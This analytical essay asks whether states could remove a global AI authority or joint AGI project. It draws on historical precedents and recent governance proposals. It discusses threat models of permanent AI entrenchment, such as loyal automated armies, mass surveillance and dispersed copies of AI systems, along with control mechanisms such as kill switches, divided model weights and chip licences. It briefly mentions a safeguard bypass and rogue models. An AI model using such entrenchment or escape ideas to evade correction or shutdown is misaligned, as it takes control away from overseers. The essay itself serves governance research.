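An authority created by many states would probably be closer to the German pattern. No parliament has power over the world's governments, so the members would have to agree to end it, under whatever voting rule they had chosen. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would start with an Executive Council of two rivals, the United States and China, and so resembles four-power Germany with fewer members. The project that Forethought describes would give the United States 52% of the votes, which is closer to the occupation of Japan. A dominant member would make an authority easier to end if it supported ending it, but much harder otherwise.

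The occupation authorities had no armies of their own, so each government could call its soldiers home. A joint AI project that owned its AI would, much like the companies, have power that no single member could withdraw. It could therefore combine the two features in the table that make removal hardest: several principals who must agree, and a body with its own means of power.

The Dutch East India Company came closest to that combination. It may be the most useful precedent for a joint project, though not a reassuring one. The company had its own soldiers, and the provinces with authority over it quarrelled for fourteen years, until a revolution and Holland's refusal to keep paying ended the dispute.

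### How far to trust these cases

Most of these bodies are in the table because they ended, which makes removal look easier than it was. Historians tend to describe a body that escapes its principal as a state. The Mughal Empire had several such bodies. In 1723, for example, the Nizam of Hyderabad, who governed much of southern India for the emperor, stopped sending him revenue. Buckler denies that this made the Nizam legally independent, since he kept making the ceremonial offerings that acknowledged the emperor. But if the emperor could not make the Nizam hand over revenue, he could hardly have dismissed him. Adding governors like the Nizam to the table would make superior force look more important.

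Edelstein's larger sample has a similar bias. He includes only occupiers who intended from the start to leave. He excludes the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe, partly because it is hard to say when it ended before 1989, and United Nations missions, arguing that local people often welcome them.

Even the occupiers in Edelstein's sample could stay far longer than they had promised. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and its prime minister, William Gladstone, ruled out an indefinite stay. By one count that Edelstein cites, Britain announced nearly 120 times by 1907 that it intended to leave. It did not fully leave until 1954. Evelyn Baring, who ran the occupation for many years, wrote that many officials arrived "with evacuation on the brain" and that all of them later stopped favoring it.

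Edelstein explains that an occupier in firm control of a territory may face no penalty for missing its own deadline, except perhaps from voters at home. Egypt is good evidence for part of the superior-force argument, because Britain had no principal above it and for seventy-two years nobody could make it keep its promise to leave.

The table also shows only a small role for the people these bodies ruled. Kosovo's Albanians took over most of the government, but elsewhere a body's creators usually arranged its end. Edelstein's longer list includes Iraq, where he judges that widespread popular opposition forced Britain to withdraw by 1932. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a summary of his later book, trouble in an occupied territory creates discontent at home for the occupier and pressure to leave. Local resistance can end a body's rule by changing what its principal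 wants. The Connections review criticises Phillips and Sharman for largely leaving colonised people out of their account, so the research on chartered companies may also understate the role of local resistance.

Ten cases are too few to establish a general law, and they are not independent. The British Crown was the principal of four of the five companies. The same four powers occupied Germany and Austria, and the Cold War shaped what happened there and in Japan. Edelstein finds that six of his seven successful occupations began around the end of the Second World War, when the occupier and the occupied country feared the same outside threat. The six include Japan, West Germany and western Austria. Fear of the Soviet Union gave Washington a reason to turn occupied countries into allies. A global authority would have no outside enemy, so its members would lack this reason to give up control.

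## Whether AI would remove the means by which these bodies were ended

States ended most of these bodies by controlling something the bodies needed, such as loans, troops or a valid charter. Some AI researchers argue that an institution run by advanced AI could provide for itself. If they are right, the history of chartered companies and occupations is a poor guide to whether states could remove a global AI authority.

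### The argument that the precedents would fail

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons governments have fallen in the past and ask whether the same things could bring one down after AGI. Foreign armies invade, as they did when they ended Hitler's planned thousand-year empire after twelve years. Leaders die, and their successors have different ideas. New technology spreads new values, as printing spread Protestant ones. Governments also fall to coups and revolutions.

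In their view, a world government run by AI could escape all four. It would have no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and engineers could store copies of them in many places. A government already far ahead of everyone else would be unlikely to lose its position to a new invention. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or refuse to stop them, but that could not happen if loyal AI had replaced the soldiers. Others succeed against loyal forces, but this becomes implausible when the government is strong enough.

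Applied to a global AI authority, the argument runs as follows.

- Governing bodies have lost power because outsiders intervened, or because people they depended on stopped supporting them.
- A global authority would face no outsiders.
- An authority run by loyal AI would not depend on people.
- Nobody could therefore remove it against its will.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that rebellion would be preventable, and consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. The chips that existed were also only enough for a few million such systems. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between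 6 and 300 each decade, and AGI could make the world far richer. They also think much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if its AI improved very quickly. It might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy. They think a consortium of states would be the hardest kind of project for outsiders to check.

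They still prefer a consortium, because its members could check one another. Suppose each national leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four of them would have to cooperate to do it. If their ambitions are independent, the chance that all four want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the leaders' ambitions may not be independent. One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, commented that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. Voters might therefore treat every national election as a contest for control of the project, and the same faction could win in several countries.

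Requiring unanimity would also make the project harder to end. If each of four members had an 80% chance of agreeing to close it, all four would agree only 41% of the time. The rule that protects against a takeover by one member would therefore produce the kind of delay seen in Germany and Austria.

### An authority with no rivals

Outside powers helped to end several of these bodies. A French invasion weakened the families behind the Dutch East India Company, Britain revoked the Royal Niger Company's charter because of its rivalry with France, and the United States wanted an independent Japan because it feared the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues more generally that an institution covering the whole world would lose an important source of pressure to change.

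But outsiders can also save a governing body. In 1857 much of the East India Company's largest army defected to the Mughal emperor, and troops from Britain rescued the Company's rule. A global authority could expect no such outside help if its own forces turned against it.

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, member states would keep their armies and the authority would have none, so it would be much weaker than the states that created it. It could ignore them only if it had first disarmed them or become stronger than they are.

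### Soldiers and officials

The UN administrator in East Timor could not have used his troops to stay in office, because their pay and careers depended on their own governments. Machines have no pay, career or home country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, warns that a dictator could build an automated army and police force that follow orders with total loyalty. Military competition may also push states to automate their forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with AI because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and that operations will then become too complex for people to oversee.

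Developers can train AI to refuse some orders. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. Likewise, a global authority's AI would refuse an order to keep the authority in power only if its developers had wanted it to.

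*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that these states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate, and that AI agents do not suffer from punishment as people do. The second is a good point, since the threat of losing a pension would not make a machine behave well. The point about loyalty matters less for removal, because a machine that reliably follows the authority's orders is as much of an obstacle to the principal as a soldier who believes in them.

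AI could also make removal easier. When the Crown took over the East India Company's army, more than 10,000 European soldiers went home rather than change employers. Engineers could build AI forces that accept any lawful change of command. Forethought expects leaders to be able to prevent rebellion "unless that ability is deliberately constrained", and Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change it by voting. The members' control would then depend on how engineers had built the AI years earlier, whereas human soldiers can decide at the last moment not to fight for a governor who has lost his legal authority.

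An AI army might also change sides if someone hacked it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a cyberattack can disable the other side's forces or give the attacker control of them. Finnveden and colleagues call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. Hacking might give states a way to remove an AI authority that they never had against the East India Company, but it would be just as useful to a criminal or a would-be dictator.

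Officials have mattered almost as much as soldiers. In Japan, ministries could soften orders they disliked, and in Kosovo most of the local police followed the new government in 2008. Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could not weaken an AI-run institution by refusing to work for it, because it would not need them. An authority would probably stop needing people only gradually, and as long as it employed human engineers, inspectors and lawyers, they could still halt its work by refusing to cooperate.

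### Money, supplies and buildings

A new AI authority would need its members' money to pay for chips and power stations, at least as much as the two East India Companies needed loans from home. It would no longer need that money once it had automated most of the economy, as MacAskill and Hadshar imagine. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to be able to supply an institution's energy and materials too.

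Before then, for a period of unknown length, the authority would have powerful AI but still buy its chips and electricity from others. Its data centres would stand on some state's territory, and even local opposition can obstruct data centres. In the first three months of 2026, it blocked or delayed 75 major projects in the United States, worth about $130 billion, according to Dalrymple's essay in DT Next. A national government could do far more, such as cut off a site's electricity or send in the police.

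Withholding chips would work more slowly, because the chips already in place would keep running. A country that made an essential part of the chips could cut off the supply alone, but only while the authority still needed new chips.

The authority could protect itself by spreading out. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing AI systems, and everything needed to rebuild the institution, in so many places that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Models are easy to copy, but a copy is useless without chips and power to run it. The states hosting this hardware would therefore keep some control until the authority had enough of it in places they could not enter.

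Governments might also be able to act against the people in charge, as Parliament could against the East India Company's directors. If the board had the final say over what the AI does, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect, a government that arrested the board might gain control of the AI too.

But that would fail if the board had ordered the AI to protect the board, or to enforce a fixed constitution whatever the board later said. Forethought describes how a dominant power could enforce such a constitution by training an AGI to uphold it, making all military and police AI answer to that AGI, and periodically reloading the AGI's original version to check that later ones had not changed. A government trying to end this arrangement would have no directors to pressure.

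### Legal title and a successor

Cancelling a company's charter mattered because lenders, courts and officers then treated the company differently. The Mughal emperor also had a strong legal claim over the East India Company, but the people the company depended on could ignore that claim. AI would not change the law, but it could greatly reduce the number of people whose response to the law matters.

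However, legal title could matter more for an authority whose AI enforced its founding document than it did for the companies. If the document let two-thirds of the members dissolve the authority, a properly built AI would carry out their decision even if the board objected.

The members would also need someone to take over. Parliament renewed the East India Company's powers partly because it had no other way to govern India, whereas Japan had a working government throughout the occupation. AI should simplify the handover, because engineers can copy an AI administration, unlike the Indian civil service. But a monopoly would leave few people outside the authority who knew how to run such an administration. Under Forethought's plan for a joint project, the founding countries would ban all other frontier training, so after some years only the project's contractors might have recent experience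 of it.

An AI authority could also give its models to a successor and secretly keep a copy, whereas the Company no longer had its regiments once the Crown had taken them over. The authority's members would therefore have to take away or monitor the chips that could run the copy.

### What states can do to AI companies

Dalrymple draws a more hopeful lesson from the East India Company, that "states can master corporations", but he warns that the chance to do so passes quickly. He thinks governments still have the means to control today's technology companies but lack the nerve to use them.

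China has been willing to confront powerful technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a co-founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators. Within days, the stock market launch of Ant Group, his financial services company, was suspended, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. In the United States, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

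In June 2026 the US government went further and made Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026).

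The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably used its power to impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

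The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it, even though hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

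The US government allowed a restricted release of Mythos on 26 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

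On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests now amount to a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its rules by October, so outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered.

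This is good evidence that owning very capable AI does not by itself protect an organisation from state control. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world, yet a letter with an uncertain legal basis was enough to make it withdraw them. Its staff and offices were subject to American courts, much as the East India Company's directors had been subject to English ones.

The government soon lifted the ban, though. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that it was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable abilities. Officials did get additional safeguards from Anthropic before lifting it. But a longer ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes, so the government had its own reasons to settle. Anthropic also kept the models throughout, because the order restricted who could use them but did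 not transfer them to the government.

MacAskill and Hadshar could accept all of this, since they already consider a company the easiest kind of AGI developer to check. The events of June 2026 are much weaker evidence about a consortium of states, which would have no government above it.

The June ban on Fable suggests that it matters where a joint project keeps its computers. If the data centres were in the United States, an American government could probably shut the project down almost as quickly as it cut off access to Fable. But France or Japan could not, and the American government could use its police to seize the project instead of closing it. Foreign users also had no say in the ban, which Chatham House says cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. A host government's power over a project is therefore a poor substitute for a power that all the members share.

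### What the argument assumes

The argument that nobody could remove a global AI authority holds only if the authority has AI that reliably obeys it, a large lead over everyone else, and its own armed force. If it lacked any of these, it would still depend on people or states that could turn against it.

Making AI obey reliably is still an unsolved problem. Finnveden and colleagues say that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, and in August 2026 the Center for American Progress referred to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this problem easier than a company does today. It would need only human-level AI, and because it could ban competitors, it could use slow and expensive checks. It could test copies of a system in many simulations, reset systems often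 to a version it trusted, and have many copies vote on important decisions.

These methods may well work for an institution that is already dominant, but an authority would first have to become dominant while using AI it could trust less. Unreliable AI would not necessarily help the authority's members either, because the AI might stop obeying anyone. Finnveden and colleagues think that failing to solve this problem would probably leave AI systems ruling the world.

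The size of the authority's lead would depend on how fast AI improved, for how long, and whether others could keep up. Anthropic's lead in June 2026 was small, since Anthropic itself said that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 could match the ability that had alarmed the government. A treaty that banned all rival projects could create a much larger lead, even if AI improved slowly. Countries outside the treaty might act before that happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if the United States were clearly pulling ahead, China might use force to stop it while China still could.

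The founders would have the most control over whether the authority had force of its own. Finnveden and colleagues' argument that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create it and given it the means to defend itself. States could decline to give it those means. The inspectors in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would not have them, so the argument hardly applies to them.

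It applies better to a joint project that builds AGI, which might start without any force and acquire it later. Forethought explains how a temporary hold on power could become permanent. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. They could start doing this well before they had the technology to stay in power indefinitely, so the other members might not realise that their last chance to intervene was passing. Parliament could correct earlier mistakes when it revised the East India Company's terms in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, but the members of an AGI project might not have twenty years to discover theirs.

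## Time limits and exit terms in proposals for an international AI project

Under most proposals to limit or pool AI development, the arrangement would end one day, but few explain how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early.

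Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project includes a deadline for replacing its first set of rules. The idea comes from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

### Intelsat's interim terms

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a company, Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

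Each member's votes matched its share of the investment. The United States started with about 60%, and a limit on new members' shares kept its share above half. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had enough votes to meet the lower requirement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

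In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate new ones. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them.

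Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. In October 1967 the United States had proposed keeping a single manager with Comsat's functions and capping any member's vote at 50%, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The agreements instead set the cap at 40% and required Comsat to give up management by 1979. They also made it easier for groups of countries to set up regional systems, which the United States had opposed.

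### Why the United States gave up its majority

The target date put little pressure on the United States, because every year of delay prolonged its majority. The duty to hold a conference mattered more, since it guaranteed the other members a negotiation. The treaty also required the new terms to give every member a say in general policy.

The United States needed the other members too. A global network was useless without ground stations in other countries, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. Both sides had expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 in the hope of a stronger one later. By 1969 the United States already had what it most wanted, a type of satellite that could serve poorer countries cheaply.

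The Americans could probably have held out longer. Until 1979 Western Europe had no rocket of its own that could send communications satellites towards the high orbit Intelsat used, and from 1965 the United States banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory. But a long deadlock would have damaged the goodwill that was one of America's main reasons for creating Intelsat.

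Competition ended Intelsat as an intergovernmental body. It lost business to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support it, and its members privatized it in 2001. A joint AGI project that banned all rival frontier training would not face this kind of competition.

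### Votes and the deadline in Forethought's plan

William MacAskill of Forethought wrote the 2026 plan and added a draft treaty in plain English. As in Intelsat, the United States would have a majority, with 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries that comply with the project's rules, whether or not they join, and offers the remaining 23% to new members. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

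Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. The other members would have at most 48%, so they could not amend it without the United States. The United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, about what the other eight founders hold together. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone.

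The plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The omission may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

Under the draft treaty, members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed. The draft does not list choosing that committee among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably pick its members and might use them to delay the deadline.

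The draft has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did and as the United Nations mandate in Kosovo does, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every offer. If the terms expired, as the East India Company's charters did unless Parliament renewed them, the United States would need the other members' consent to keep the project going. But the ban on outside training would presumably expire too, and it would be unclear who controlled the models the project owned.

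There is no withdrawal clause either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, but the need for unanimous agreement gives the United States a veto.

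Forethought wants an interim arrangement because people could design a better permanent one later, after more thought and with AGI's help. That is a good reason to wait, but the other members would probably lose bargaining power in the meantime, whereas Intelsat's members expected to gain it. If the first AGI project could become a world government, as Forethought thinks possible, five years after AGI may be too late to renegotiate with whoever controls it. Forethought notes that the United States might not accept a deal like Intelsat's if it expected its dominance to grow.

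### Kill switches and divided keys

If the United States wanted to keep its majority when the deadline arrived, it could outvote the other founders, so they would need some physical control over the AI. The project would own the models, and half its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill's plan adds two safeguards against an American takeover, the shared kill switches and the divided model weights, but the draft treaty includes neither.

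Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests dividing the weights using Shamir's Secret Sharing. Engineers would encrypt the weights, hide the key as a point on a curve, and give each of the nine founders a different point on the same curve. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five points would fit every possible key, so they would reveal nothing about it.

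Any four founders could therefore refuse to unlock the weights. But this protects only stored models. A model in daily use would normally already be unlocked, so a government that seized the data centre might be able to keep it running or copy it.

Kill switches could stop a running model if the host country could not disable them first. They would give the other founders a strong threat, but those founders would have good reasons not to use it, because their own economies might depend on the AI by then. MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept shared switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with an alternative in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, that could leave the United States with half the project's computing power.

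MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively than he feared and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for creating the project.

### Companies under a host government

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that would not create an international body, so there would be none to end. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. People and governments around the world could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company. Bostrom considers this model close to the present situation and says he is not strongly convinced it is the best one.

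If a company grew too powerful, the host government could use its ordinary laws, courts and police to block a product or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could make a leading AI company withdraw its models within hours.

Bostrom would make it harder for the host to go further and seize the company. The host would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would spread its data centres across several countries, and its shareholders would include powerful people with a personal interest in defending its property. The East India Company's shareholders in the House of Commons protected that company in much the same way.

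These protections make more sense if the main danger is the host government. Other governments could use their votes as shareholders, restrict the company's sales in their countries or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom also mentions a mechanism that would let a set number of parties jointly disable important hardware. A country with no data centres, few shares and a small market would have little influence.

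The model has no end date. Bostrom intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence and hopes leaders will then see what changes are needed, perhaps with advice from AI. But he does not explain who could impose those changes on a company or host government that wanted to keep its position.

### An agreement with no end date

The agreement against superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date, but its Executive Council could relax the limits, for example after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems. The Council would hold a review conference every three years and invite all members, but only the Council could amend the agreement.

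Every Council decision would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place after the other wanted to end them. Each of the four powers occupying Germany was similarly able to prolong their joint authority there. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten or loosen some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

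The Council would have to agree on the technical body's budget and on a new or reappointed director every four years, and no director could serve more than two terms. The United States or China could therefore stop the body from operating by refusing to agree, but the ban on large training runs would remain legally in force.

A country could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its AI hardware. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), requires only six months' notice and a statement of reasons for withdrawal.

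These terms would work against a small country but much less well against the two leading ones. If the United States gave notice and then kept its chips, China would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and an attack on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. Each country could install kill switches in the other's data centres, or AI chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed the chips' licences. Licences would give countries better leverage than military force, because a country could withhold one without attacking anyone.

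### Does an easy exit encourage cheating?

An authority that its members can easily end or leave may struggle to enforce its rules. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one country that left to race towards superintelligence might lead others to follow. A known end date creates a similar problem. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to expire could spend its last years preparing to expand. The agreement might then have to restrict those preparations too, making it harder to enforce. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. And if sanctions were going to end with the agreement, the threat of them would deter few cheats in the final year.

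Finke still recommends an end date. He assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under those conditions, a government with no lawful way out might never sign the agreement, or would be more likely to break it if it changed its mind about the risks.

He suggests that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. This clause would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, but a member that wanted to race could also use it.

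Scher and colleagues respond to proposals for a short pause by arguing that five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. They would rather have a long agreement that leaders could shorten than a short one that leaders would have to extend.

Past treaties don't settle the dispute. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It left in 2003 to develop nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it for everyone on two years' notice after a minimum term, and Japan did so. Finke still considers the naval treaty a relative success. He would leave early withdrawal out of an AI agreement if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

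The disagreement depends largely on whether ending an authority too early or too late would be harder to correct. The United Nations could return to East Timor after leaving too soon, but nobody could undo the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence. This favours a long agreement if the authority only inspects and its members keep their own armies. The argument is weaker for a project that owns the most advanced AI, because its members might be equally unable to remove it if it stayed too long.
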